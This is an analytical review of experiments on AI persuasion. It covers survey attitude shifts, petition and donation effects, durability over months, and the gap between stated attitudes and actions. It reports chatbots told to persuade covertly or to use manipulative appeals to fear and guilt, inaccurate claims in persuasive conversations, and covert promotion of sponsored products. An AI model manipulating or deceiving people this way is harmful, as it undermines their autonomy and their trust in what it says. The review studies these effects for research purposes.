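# The attitude–behavior gap in AI persuasion studies

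## What do AI persuasion experiments measure?

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people think or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and most of these studies are survey experiments. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement, chat with a model that argues for it, and then rate their agreement again. Researchers treat the change in ratings as the model's influence.

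An attitude is what a person says they think of a policy, candidate or organization. An intention is what they say they will do, such as how likely they are to vote. Behavior is an observed action, such as a signature, a donation or a recorded vote. A conversation may change one of these without changing the others. The attitude–behavior gap is the difference between a treatment's effect on stated attitudes and its effect on actions. Much of the public worry about persuasive AI is about actions, especially in elections, but most of the evidence consists of attitude ratings.

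### The standard design

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues published the fullest example of the method, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, in *Science* in December 2025. Several of them work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI.

The researchers recruited UK adults through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. Each recruit first wrote a few sentences about what they would change in the world, and a language model screened out incoherent answers. The researchers then randomly assigned each participant one political issue, such as whether the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing became more expensive. Participants answered three questions on scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it would be a bad idea (scored in reverse) and whether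 it would have good consequences.

Participants were then randomly assigned to conditions. Most talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a particular stance, or to strengthen their agreement if they already held it, without revealing this goal. In two of the three studies, a small control group chatted with a model about something harmless, such as cats or working from home. Conversations ran from 2 to 10 turns. Participants could leave after two turns and still collect their fee, but the persuasive conversations lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes on average. Everyone then answered the same three questions again.

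The treatment effect is the average second rating in the persuasion group minus the average second rating in the control group, adjusted for participants' first ratings. The control group accounts for the small drift in people's answers when they are asked the same question twice, even if nobody has argued with them. But someone who has just spent nine minutes with a chatbot that kept praising Net Zero can still guess what the second questionnaire is for, unlike someone who has been talking about cats. Some of the measured difference could therefore be a demand effect, meaning that participants give the answers they think the researchers want.

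Between December 2024 and May 2025 the team tested 19 language models on 707 issue stances. The paper's headline count of 76,977 participants is the total across the three studies, and some people took part more than once. Going by Prolific account numbers, there were 42,357 different people.

Among the leading models of that time, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved the average rating by 11.8 points in conversation, the larger GPT-4.5 by 10.5, and xAI's Grok-3 by 9.1. A 200-word written message from GPT-4o moved it by 6.1 points, much less than a conversation did. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training method. They used a statistical model to select the 500 conversations predicted to be the most persuasive, then measured their actual effect, which averaged 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among people who had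 initially disagreed.

Information, or at least the appearance of it, seemed to drive these shifts. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbots one of eight rhetorical strategies, including storytelling and appeals to moral values. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, the number of checkable claims in a conversation correlated strongly with the attitude change (r = 0.77, though with a very wide margin of error), and each extra claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. An automated fact-checker rated 30% of the claims in the 500 most persuasive conversations inaccurate. Falsehood did not seem to help, though, since one model became no more persuasive when told to make things up. Because the researchers randomized the strategies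 and not the claims, something else about fact-heavy conversations could explain part of the effect.

Comparisons like these are arguably the most useful part of the paper, since readers can use them to judge which techniques to worry about. But they rank techniques by their effect on ratings. Hackenburg and colleagues defend the rankings against the objection that paid survey-takers are unlike the public, citing earlier work in which effects among such people correlated strongly with effects in nationally representative samples. That defense addresses who was in the study, but not whether the same techniques would rank highest if the outcome were an action.

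### What a ten-point shift means

Persuasion researchers usually report these effects in percentage points, which are easy to misread because the term has two meanings. A percentage point is one unit on a 0–100 agreement scale, but one person in a hundred when the outcome is yes or no, such as signing a petition.

Take ten people who rate a policy before and after a conversation, and suppose the average rises by 10 points. There are many ways to get there:

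- All ten move from 20 to 30. Everyone still opposes the policy, and nobody has changed sides.
- Nine stay put and one goes from 0 to 100. One person in ten has changed sides, completely.
- All ten move from 45 to 55. Every one of them has crossed the midpoint, and none has moved far.

The same average can occur whether 0%, 10% or 100% of people switch. To find out how many did, researchers have to look at the individual answers or ask a yes-or-no question.

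Someone persuaded to support Net Zero may not change their vote. They may care more about hospitals, already support the party that promises Net Zero, or not vote at all. Estimating how an average shift in opinion on one policy would affect votes requires knowing how much that policy counts in people's choices, which the standard design does not measure.

### Candidates and stated votes

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) came closer to measuring behavior. Its experiments covered the 2024 US presidential election, the 2025 Canadian federal election and the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants talked to a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates. Before and after the conversation, they rated their preference between the two on a 0–100 scale, said whom they would vote for if the election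 were held that day, and said how likely they were to vote.

These experiments compared people who talked to a chatbot supporting one candidate with people who talked to a chatbot supporting the other. None included a group that received no persuasion. The reported differences combine the effects of two chatbots arguing in opposite directions, so they aren't directly comparable to the 9 to 12 points in the *Science* study. If both chatbots were equally effective, each would account for about half of the difference.

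| Election | Candidate preference (points on 0–100 scale) | Would vote for the chatbot's candidate (people per 100) | Likelihood of voting, among that candidate's supporters (points on 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 2.9 | Harris 3.1; Trump 2.2 | Harris 2.1; Trump 2.2 |
| Canada | 10.0 | Carney 8.4; Poilievre 9.8 | Carney 0.5\*; Poilievre 1.6\* |
| Poland | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5; Nawrocki 6.3 | Trzaskowski 4.4; Nawrocki −2.0\* |

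An asterisk (\*) marks a figure that is not statistically distinguishable from zero. The Canadian and Polish figures come from the conditions in which Lin and colleagues placed no special restriction on how the chatbot argued.

Stated vote choice moved by about as much as the preference ratings did. Average ratings can change without anyone changing their vote, so this is some reason to think that the ratings reflected more than small shifts, such as from 20 to 22. The US vote-choice analysis was exploratory, meaning that the team had not committed to it in advance. The effects in Canada and Poland were about three times as large as in the US, where both candidates were extremely well known.

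Participants' stated likelihood of voting rose by about two points in the US, did not clearly move in Canada, and in Poland rose only among one candidate's supporters. Part of the problem is that the typical participant had already claimed to be 100% certain to vote, or very nearly, which left little or no room for an increase. Among Americans who started below 100, the difference between the two chatbots was larger, at 4.0 points for Trump supporters and 5.2 for Harris supporters. In Canada, supporters who started below the median rose by more than 5 points after talking to their own candidate's chatbot. But that is a simple before-and-after comparison, and people who give a low answer the first time tend to give a higher one the second time anyway. Lin and colleagues attribute the falls among Poles who started at 100 to the same effect, regression to the mean.

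These experiments did not record whether participants voted. Referees raised this point in the review file for *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (2025), when they reviewed an earlier version that covered only the US election and a Massachusetts ballot measure. One referee noted that the team had not measured turnout, donations or any other real behavior, and doubted whether a shift of 2 or 3 points on a 100-point scale would matter much in a national election full of competing messages. Another pointed out that a committed supporter who moves from 100 to 98 has changed very little, and asked how many people had crossed the midpoint of the scale.

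### From intention to action

Psychologists debated the link between intention and behavior long before chatbots. People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. Paschal Sheeran's 2002 review found an average correlation of 0.53 between intention and behavior, which is high for the field. But this correlation can arise even if intentions don't cause behavior. For example, someone might both plan to run and go running because they enjoy it.

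For *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Sheeran collected 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment or control group, strengthened the treated group's intentions, and then measured behavior. On average, intentions rose by 0.66 standard deviations and behavior changed by 0.36. The average treated person had a stronger intention than about 75% of the control group, but outdid only about 64% of it in behavior. Sheeran and Webb later concluded more generally in *The Intention-Behavior Gap* that you cannot judge how much changing something will change behavior from how well it predicts behavior.

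On average, changing intentions changes behavior by a bit more than half as much. That ratio doesn't justify cutting every published AI persuasion effect in half, because Webb and Sheeran started from intentions, while most AI studies stop at attitudes, one step further back. The 0.36 is also an average over very different treatments, some of which may have changed behavior through routes unrelated to intention. And much of the experimental work in this tradition is about health, where a behavior such as exercising more is private and goes on for months, unlike signing a petition, which takes a minute. Sheeran, Maki and colleagues gathered 193 experimental tests from that field alone in *The impact of changing attitudes, norms, and self-efficacy on health-related intentions and behavior*.

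*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) argues that studies of AI persuasion have measured attitudes almost exclusively. It argues that conclusions about which techniques work may therefore mislead, because effects on attitudes and on behavior do not always correspond. Its own experiments with real petitions showed no correlation between the two kinds of effect. Four of the five authors had also worked on the *Science* paper, so they are partly criticizing their own earlier method.

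The older work cited as evidence of an attitude–behavior gap does not all concern the same gap. Daniel O'Keefe's 2021 article on message testing is the closest fit. It examines whether the message that performs better on attitudes or intentions would also perform better on behavior. Silvia Saccardo and colleagues (2024) examined whether behavioral-science findings about promoting vaccination carry over to the field, and Alexander Coppock and Donald Green (2015) reviewed how well laboratory and field results in social science correspond. These last two comparisons concern setting at least as much as outcome, since both laboratory and field studies can record either opinions or actions. A technique that works in the laboratory might fail in the field because attitudes are a poor guide to action or because people at home are not paying attention, and these problems call for different remedies.

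### Why attitudes remain the usual outcome

Few researchers measure behavior, partly because ballots are secret. In the US, public records show who voted, and researchers can match them to survey participants, but no record shows whom a person voted for. Studies of vote choice therefore have to rely on what people say.

Statistical power is less obvious and probably matters as much. Lin and colleagues had 2,306 people in their US experiment, and the first rating predicted the second so well that they could estimate the 2.9-point effect to within about 0.9 points either way. If the outcome had been a yes-or-no action that half of people take anyway, with no earlier measurement to adjust for, the same sample would have given a margin of about 4 points either way, too wide to distinguish a 2.9-point effect from zero. Shrinking that margin to 0.9 points would take around twenty times as many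 paid participants.

Trying to change real votes also raises an ethical problem, because an experiment that succeeded would have interfered, if only slightly, in a real election, perhaps with false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues told participants afterwards that the chatbot had been built to persuade them, and encouraged anyone whose views had shifted to think about why. Such a debriefing can undo some of the damage to people's opinions, but it can't change votes they have already cast.

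Petition signatures and small donations are easier to measure. They happen within minutes of the conversation with the AI, and researchers can legally observe them and build them into the survey.

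## Does AI persuasion change what people do, and do attitude shifts predict it?

A short conversation with a chatbot can get people to act, at least when the action is easy and comes straight after the chat. It is much less clear whether the conversations that change attitudes the most also produce the most action. The main evidence on both points comes from two preregistered experiments with a total of 14,779 UK adults, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg et al., 2026).

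### The petition experiments

The first experiment ran in September 2025 and the second in March 2026. Each used eight real petitions, and the researchers randomly assigned one to each participant. The sponsors included the civil-liberties group Liberty, the Woodland Trust and Save the Children, and the causes included facial recognition, proportional representation and the treatment of pigs. Participants rated their support for the petition and its sponsor on 7-point scales, then chatted with an AI model for about seven minutes. For four in five participants, the model had instructions to get them to sign without revealing that goal. The rest, the control group, discussed a neutral topic such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

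Afterwards, every participant could sign by opening a separate website, entering their first name, last name and email address, agreeing to receive emails from the organization, and clicking a button. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, which excluded anyone who said yes out of politeness and then closed the window.

Participants could also help the sponsor financially. In the first experiment, they could give away part of a bonus of 50p to £4 and click a button up to 100 times to raise 3p a click. In both experiments, they could leave some charity money with the sponsor or send it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator.

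| Difference from the control group | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8 people per 100 | +19.7 people per 100 |
| Left charity money with the sponsor | +11.3 people per 100 | +6.1 people per 100 |
| Gave from their own bonus | +4.9% of the bonus (about 8p) | not measured |
| Clicked to raise money | +2.3 clicks | not measured |
| Support for the petition | +0.20 standard deviations with facts about the issue; +0.07 with randomly chosen prompts | +0.15 standard deviations |

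The effect on clicking depends heavily on one petition, about child poverty, and is not distinguishable from zero without it. The other results held up across petitions. Chatbots had a large effect on signing, which is free, and a small effect on giving away one's own money, though the units differ too much for an exact comparison.

The effect on signing the petition was also more than twice the effect on support for it, measured in standard deviations. A yes-or-no outcome has a standard deviation of at most 50 percentage points, so the 19.7-point effect on signing is at least 0.39 standard deviations. By contrast, in Webb and Sheeran's review of older experiments, behavior changed only about half as much as intentions.

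One reason may be that the control group had been talking about sweeteners before they saw a petition about pigs, while the others had just spent several minutes discussing the cause with a chatbot that was trying to get them to sign. Neither experiment included a group that only read a short appeal, so it is hard to know how much of the effect required a conversation with an AI. Hackenburg and colleagues compared their results with earlier petition experiments, including some with face-to-face canvassing, and found effects of similar size or larger, but those experiments varied a great deal.

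### Why the researchers distrust attitude measures

The two experiments also varied how the chatbots argued. The first combined five AI models with three kinds of instructions, making 15 conditions. For each condition, the researchers estimated the effects on support for the petition and on signing it. These two effects were uncorrelated (r = 0.05). The second experiment compared eight persuasion strategies, and again there was little sign of a relationship between the effects (r = 0.18).

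Some of the eight strategies came from research on getting people to act. One had the chatbot help participants plan when, where and how they would act. Others led them through a series of small commitments, appealed to their emotions, or asked them to imagine regretting doing nothing. Two provided information, one about the issue and the other about what one person's action can achieve. The last was a combined prompt that let the model choose among the others.

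The combined prompt raised signing the most, by 23.7 points, followed by planning at 21.2 and small commitments at 20.6. Information about the issue raised it the least, by 16.2 points, although it was among the best at changing attitudes. In the first experiment, information prompts changed attitudes nearly three times as much as randomly chosen prompts did, but had about the same effect on signing (12 points against 13).

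The 2025 *Science* study identified fact-heavy conversation as the main driver of AI persuasion. The petition experiments reproduced that result for attitudes. Conditions in which participants said they had learned more also changed attitudes more (r = 0.87 in the first experiment and 0.85 in the second). But reported learning had a weak negative correlation with the effect on petition signing (r = −0.15 and −0.16).

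Attitudes moved mainly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from those who did. The signing effect therefore looks more like what political scientists call mobilization, which gets people who already agree to act, than persuasion, which changes minds. A supporter who already rates a petition 7 out of 7 cannot rate it any higher but can still sign it. The researchers checked whether this limit could explain the pattern and concluded that it could not.

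If they are right, attitude studies can miss an effect that matters a lot to campaigns. A chatbot that got a thousand sympathetic people to sign might barely change the average rating.

### How much the correlations can show

Both correlations are imprecise because they are estimated from only fifteen and eight conditions. By the standard approximation, the 95% interval is about −0.47 to 0.55 for the first and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. The data are therefore compatible with attitudes being either a fairly good guide to which approach gets more signatures or a misleading one.

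Random error in the signing rates pulls the observed correlation toward zero, even if the true correlation is strong. Each condition in the first experiment had only about 430 people, so its signing rate has a margin of error of up to nearly 5 points either way. In the second experiment, each strategy had about 1,000 people and a margin of up to 3 points, but the best and worst strategies differed by only 7.5 points.

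Noise probably explains only part of the weak correlation. Judging from the paper's test for differences among the eight strategies, very roughly a third of the variation in their signing effects was due to chance. That would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.8, still far above the observed 0.18. The bigger problem in the second experiment is that there were only eight strategies and all of them worked about equally well, which left little variation in signing for attitudes to predict.

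The choice of strategies may also partly explain why the effects on attitudes and behavior differed. Planning prompts are meant to get people to act on views they already hold, so it would be surprising if they changed attitudes as much as presenting many facts did.

Even if the true correlation across prompts were zero, individual people's attitudes could still predict their actions. Suppose one prompt turns 20 indifferent people into supporters, and all 20 sign. Another prompt does the same, but also moves 40 strong opponents to mild opposition, and none of those 40 sign. The second prompt changes attitudes more but gets the same number of signatures. With both prompts, the people who signed are the ones who came to support the cause. Sheeran's review found a link between individuals' intentions and their behavior, and *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found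 a somewhat weaker one for exercise (r = 0.41).

For the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues preregistered only the average effects on the six outcomes. They added the correlation and the analyses of information and learning afterwards, then preregistered them for the second experiment, where the correlation is least certain. The comparison of supporters with non-supporters was exploratory.

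The result for information prompts is more convincing than the correlations because it compares large groups directly. In the second experiment, issue information trailed the average of the other strategies by about 4 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3. The first experiment found hardly any difference. It seems fairly safe to say that the advantage of facts on attitude scales did not carry over to signing. It is less certain that facts are worse than other approaches at getting signatures.

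### Cases where attitudes and actions agree

Older research gives more support to attitude measures. O'Keefe's 2021 article, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, covers 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message. The relative effectiveness of the different versions was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behavior. The petition paper cites the article as evidence of a gap, but the article's main conclusion suggests the opposite. Intentions were an especially good guide to behavior. If that holds for chatbots, researchers who can't observe behavior could learn a good deal by asking people what they plan to do.

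A direct comparison between AI and people also gave the same answer for attitudes and behavior. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations. Survey participants had text conversations with either a canvasser or an AI model and were not told which. On policy questions, AI moved attitudes by 5.9 points more than the canvassers did.

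The team then ran a separate experiment in which canvassers from the same firm asked participants to donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The firm had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, made the same request to other participants. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21p, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6%. More people gave after talking to the AI, and those who gave donated larger amounts.

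A forecast based only on the attitude results would have been right that AI would raise more money than the canvassers, but would probably have underestimated the gap. AI's effect was about twice the canvassers' on attitudes and three times theirs on donations. But the experiments also differed in other ways. The attitude experiment covered ten policy issues and told several models to provide information about them, while the donation experiment used one charity and told one model to explain what a donation would achieve. The canvassers also had to type, which is not how they usually work.

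The £1 experiment also had a much larger effect on giving than the first petition experiment, in which participants gave only 4.9% more of their bonus. The chatbots in the petition experiment were mostly trying to get signatures, and donations were a by-product. A well-known charity and a newer model may also have increased giving in the £1 experiment.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) found a similar but smaller agreement. Participants read short social media posts for cancer charities and divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Posts written by GPT-4.5 raised slightly more money than posts written by people, and readers also rated them more persuasive.

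Together, these results suggest that attitude measures may be able to detect a large difference, such as the one between AI and canvassers, but may be unreliable for choosing among similarly effective prompts. That would make the rankings of techniques in attitude studies less useful than they look.

### Policy, money and health

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured beliefs and actions across a wider range of subjects. It tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, a choice between two investment funds, or a choice between two health supplements, and the model argued for one side. In one condition the researchers told it to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in another they gave it only the goal.

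The control group read information cards that also favored one side. The study therefore measured how much better the chatbot did than one-sided reading material, which is a harder test than comparing it with a chat about recycling.

Each topic had two tasks, one involving a commitment and the other money. For policies, participants could agree to sign an anonymous petition and donate part of their bonus to a non-profit. Those in the investment study could ask to consult a financial adviser and stake a small extra bonus on their chosen strategy. Those in the health study could ask to consult a health adviser and give up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. Participants learned only afterwards that the non-profits, funds and supplements were fictitious.

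The table shows the number of people per 100, first for the cards, then for the chatbot with manipulative instructions. The column on changing sides covers only people who initially leaned the other way.

| Subject | Changed sides | Commitment task | Money task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31 → 49 | 34 → 40 | 12 → 15\* |
| Investment | 35 → 65 | 17 → 20\* | 52 → 62 |
| Health | 46 → 55 | 20 → 21\* | 10 → 11\* |

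An asterisk (\*) again marks a difference not statistically distinguishable from zero. The chatbot without manipulative instructions produced similar results on all six tasks.

Beliefs changed much more than actions did. But investment, the subject with the largest change in beliefs, also had the largest effect on the money task, and health had the smallest effect on both. Three subjects with different tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but these results don't support the idea that attitudes and actions are unrelated.

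The petition always matched the opinion the participant had just given, even if the chatbot had failed to convince them. Similarly, participants staked their bonus on whatever mix of funds they had chosen. A conversation could therefore make people more willing to act on their own views without bringing them closer to the chatbot's.

Participants in India were more willing than those in the UK and US to make commitments on policy and health, although fewer of them grew more convinced of their initial view. Akbulut and colleagues pooled the chatbot and control groups for this comparison, so the difference may reflect how willing people in each country are to sign or pay in general.

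Shopping is a different kind of action because the customer already intends to choose something. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) had 2,012 regular readers pick an e-book from a catalog in which one in five titles was secretly sponsored. When a search engine placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% of people chose one, compared with 61.2% when a chatbot actively promoted them. Participants could then keep their book or swap it for $1. Only about a third kept it, with no clear difference between conditions, so the chatbot changed which book people picked without clearly making them value it more.

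### Easy actions, taken immediately

All of these actions required little effort or money. Signing a petition takes a minute and brings some unwanted email, and the donations came out of small bonuses that participants had only just received. Giving away 21p of an unexpected £1 bonus is a smaller commitment than setting up a monthly donation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to higher-stakes behavior such as getting vaccinated or changing one's diet.

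Participants were also paid to take part. A chatbot can persuade people only if they engage with it, and outside a survey many people would have closed the chat.

Measuring behavior does not eliminate demand effects either. *When Reported Intentions Don’t Match Behavior* (Ji, 2026) raises the concern that people who realize a study is trying to persuade them may overstate what they intend to do. People could also sign a petition just to please the researchers. Requiring a real name and email address probably deters some of them, but maybe not all.

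Even when people sign a petition to please a researcher, the organization gets a real signature and an email address. But a campaign that contacts people at home can't count on the same politeness. This problem affects comparisons between two persuaders less. The people who talked to a canvasser and those who talked to the AI were in the same survey, with the same charity and the same £1, so a wish to please the researchers can't easily explain why the AI raised three times as much.

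In all of these experiments, participants acted within minutes of the conversation, while the arguments were still fresh. Voters usually have days or weeks between talking to a chatbot and voting, during which they can forget its arguments and many other people try to change their minds.

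## How long do the effects last?

Most of the attitude change a chatbot produces disappears within about a month, but a small part can remain ten months later. There is much less evidence on actions. When researchers gave people a second chance to donate several months after a conversation, they found no lasting effect, although they could easily have missed a small one.

### How researchers measure durability

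Researchers ask participants the same questions again weeks or months later. The control group matters even more the second time, because other events may have changed people's views in the meantime. If a heatwave increases everyone's support for climate policy, only the difference between the groups reflects the chatbot's influence. Durability is the later difference as a percentage of the first, so an effect that shrinks from 10 points to 4 has a durability of 40%.

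Some participants don't take the follow-up survey, which shrinks the sample when the effect has become smaller and harder to detect. Dropout can also bias the result. If people who regretted being persuaded avoided the second survey, the effect would look more durable than it was. Researchers usually calculate the difference between groups at both surveys using only the people who returned, and check whether similar shares of each group returned.

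A less obvious problem is that people can take part more than once. In their experiments comparing AI with human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues recorded 16,088 conversations about policy with 4,055 people, or about four each. Each person's conversations within a study covered different issues, but an issue could come up again in a later study. Someone who had been in the control group for an issue might then talk to a chatbot arguing for it, which would make the lasting effect look smaller than it is.

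### The first two months

*General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026), which was not about politics, had the shortest follow-up, at two weeks. An AI dialogue made people more willing to accept that they might be wrong, and the measured effect was the same size at follow-up. But with 400 participants, the margin of error on the change was about half the size of the effect, so the true effect could have shrunk by nearly half.

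Effects on policy views faded faster. In the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people for their views again one month after they had talked to GPT-4o. By then, 36% of the immediate effect remained for a set of ten issues and 42% for a much broader set.

Lin and colleagues followed up their US election experiment after more than a month, and 84% of participants returned. They estimated that 34% of the change in candidate preference had survived (95% interval 23% to 44%), or 25% if none of the change survived among people who did not return. They based these estimates on whether people whose preference had moved further during the conversation were also further from their starting point at the follow-up, rather than on a comparison of the two groups. This method is more sensitive because a group comparison includes many people whose preference never moved.

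This method doesn't isolate the chatbot's causal effect, as Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) cautioned when they used it in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Anything that shifts a person's second and third answers but not the first will look like a lasting effect of the chatbot.

Even careless answering can produce this pattern. Suppose nobody is persuaded, and every answer is the person's settled view plus a random error in placing the slider. Someone whose first answer was too low by accident will tend to answer higher both times afterwards, which looks like a lasting change. Adjusting for the first answer, as Lin and colleagues did, only partly solves this. If the errors are small compared with the differences between people, the method would still show a durability of nearly 50%, even though nobody was persuaded. In the simulations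 they ran to support the method, Lin and colleagues assumed that the first two answers contain no such errors.

The plain comparison gave 26%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The results for stated votes show how noisy this estimate was. By follow-up, the effect on voting for Harris had barely changed, from 3.1 people per 100 to 3.0, while the effect on voting for Trump had fallen from 2.2 to zero. It's hard to see why one effect would last and the other vanish, so chance is the most likely explanation. The election study is therefore compatible with the *Science* figures but adds little to them.

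Effects on conspiracy beliefs may last longer. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) followed people for two months after a chatbot argued against a conspiracy theory they believed, and their belief in it stayed lower.

Costello and colleagues later tested whether debunking one conspiracy theory makes people less likely to believe the next one. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, they had a chatbot argue with people who suspected a plot. When a second attempt followed two months later, people from the debunking group had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it.

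A similar experiment after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk gave weaker results. About a month later, the debunking group was no less suspicious about a new attack on a church in Michigan (a difference of 0.5 points, interval −2.4 to 3.3). It scored 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, but that difference was barely significant, and there were signs that the groups returned for the follow-up at different rates.

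### Up to ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited back everyone from their experiments with human persuaders, who ranged from ordinary survey-takers to professional canvassers and world-champion debaters. Roughly two-thirds of the people who had discussed policy (2,782) rated their attitudes again, after a delay of 5 to 10 months (median 10). The table shows effects on the 0–100 attitude scale for the conversations covered by the follow-up.

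| | Right after the conversation | 5–10 months later | 95% interval for the later effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, compared with control | 12.9 | 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.3 |
| Human persuaders, compared with control | 7.3 | 0.4 | −1.1 to 1.9 |
| AI, compared with human persuaders | 5.6 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 2.4 |

AI kept about 14% of its effect and the human persuaders kept about 5%. This is only weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer, because the interval for human persuaders extends to about a quarter of their original effect. Hackenburg and colleagues did not preregister the follow-up, but they reused the statistical models they had preregistered for the original experiments. Similar shares of the AI and human groups returned, and AI's lead remained after the researchers adjusted for dropout.

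People from the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus about 4.5 months after their conversation and could again give some of it to Save the Children. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7p to 1.4p (interval −2.2p to 5.0p), so probably no more than about a third of the original lead remained.

That doesn't show that effects on giving fade faster than effects on attitudes. If 14% of AI's original 21p effect had remained, the remaining effect would have been about 3p. The original experiment had a control group of just 341 people and could measure AI's effect only to within about 5p, so a follow-up with fewer people would probably have missed an effect of 3p. Some participants may also have felt they had already done enough for the charity, and more of them would have been in the AI group.

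### The shape of the decay

If 40% of the effect survived each month, 16% would remain after two months, 1% after five and 0.01% after ten. But the long follow-up found that about 14% remained. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because even the bottom of the interval, 0.4 points, is 3% of the original effect. That is more than the 1% expected after five months, so the people who returned that early can't explain the gap either.

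Attitudes therefore seem to fall back quickly at first and slowly afterwards. The share of the effect that remains drops from 40% after one month to 14% after ten, a loss of about 11% of what is left each month, compared with 60% in the first month. These numbers are rough because they combine two sets of experiments. The one-month figures come from a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the ten-month figure comes mostly from newer models and longer conversations. Neither team measured the same people at both points.

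As with the immediate effect, the average doesn't show how the remaining change is distributed across people. Everyone might keep a seventh of their initial change, or one person in seven might keep all of it and the rest none. The second outcome would be much more valuable to a campaign.

### Why conspiracy beliefs might last longer

Conspiracy beliefs might stay weakened while policy views drift back for two plausible reasons. A conspiracy theory makes factual claims, and someone who learns that a key piece of evidence was fake may never find it convincing again. Opinions on taxes or immigration depend more on values and party loyalty, which a nine-minute conversation changes little. People also keep hearing about taxes and immigration from politicians, newspapers and friends, whereas they rarely hear about many conspiracy theories unless they look for them.

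Costello and colleagues say facts and evidence are key to debunking. But facts also worked best on policy attitudes in the *Science* study, and most of that effect was gone in a month, so facts alone can't explain why debunking lasts longer. The difference may come partly from how the experiments choose topics. In the debunking experiments, participants describe in their own words a theory they believe, and the chatbot responds to that. In the policy experiments, the researchers assign an issue at random, and many participants may never have cared about it. Opinions that people form during a survey, on subjects they never think about, are probably easy to lose. This remains a guess, because no experiment described here compared the two kinds of belief directly.

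### Does persistence rule out demand effects?

Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting months are hard to explain as a demand effect alone. Someone who moved a slider to be polite has little reason to move it to the same place ten months later, when they may not remember which side the chatbot was on. As with the donations, AI's lead over human persuaders is even harder to explain as a demand effect.

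But the argument covers only the part of the effect that lasted. The other 86% could have been real persuasion that wore off, or politeness that ended with the survey. A mixture of the two would produce the kind of decay the follow-ups suggest, with a steep drop as the politeness disappears and a slow decline in the real change. The persistence shows that the immediate effect was not purely a demand effect, but it does not show how much of the effect was due to demand.

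The same researchers invited participants back to answer the same three questions, so those who remembered being persuaded may also have wanted to seem consistent. This is more likely after one month than after ten.

### Signatures and votes

How long an effect lasts matters more for some actions than for others. A petition signature still counts if the signer has lost interest by the following week, but a monthly donor who loses interest can cancel.

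To affect a vote, the change must last until the person votes. By the figures above, a conversation that moves someone by 13 points in January would leave them about 2 points more favorable in November. A campaign with a persuasive chatbot would therefore do better to use it in the last few days before the election. Postal voting can shorten the delay, since a voter with a ballot at home can fill it in right after the chat, much as participants signed a petition.

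The change must also withstand opposing messages. The follow-ups test this to some extent, because participants read the news and talked to other people in the intervening months. But most of the policies probably got far less attention than the candidates in a national election do. In the US experiment, Lin and colleagues asked people how closely they had followed election news over the past month. They found no clear sign that people who followed it closely lost more of the change in candidate preference, or that people who could recall something from the conversation kept more of it. We can't infer much from either result about voters whom the other side is also trying to persuade.

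### Repeated conversations

All of these follow-ups measure the effect that remains after one conversation about a subject, but people may discuss politics with chatbots many times. In *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026), Italian adults talked to the same AI model once a week for four weeks, always about the same topic, such as climate change or health misinformation. After each session, they reported how much the conversation had changed their opinion and how they would divide a hypothetical €100 between themselves and a charity.

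The design can't show whether persuasion builds up. The study had no control group without the conversations, and the researchers told the models to point out fallacies in people's arguments, not to persuade people of a particular position. Fewer than a third of the 2,644 people who registered completed all four sessions, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the topic or in talking to AI.

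Whether the effects of repeated conversations add up makes a large difference. As a rough calculation, suppose someone has a persuasive conversation every month for ten months, and each initially makes them 13 points more favorable, with the effect fading along the curve described above. A month after the last conversation, they would be about 5 points more favorable if only the latest one counts, but more than 30 points more favorable if the effects add up. The true figure is probably well below 30, because later conversations would repeat many of the same arguments and people who already agree can't shift as far.

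## How much would these effects matter outside a paid survey?

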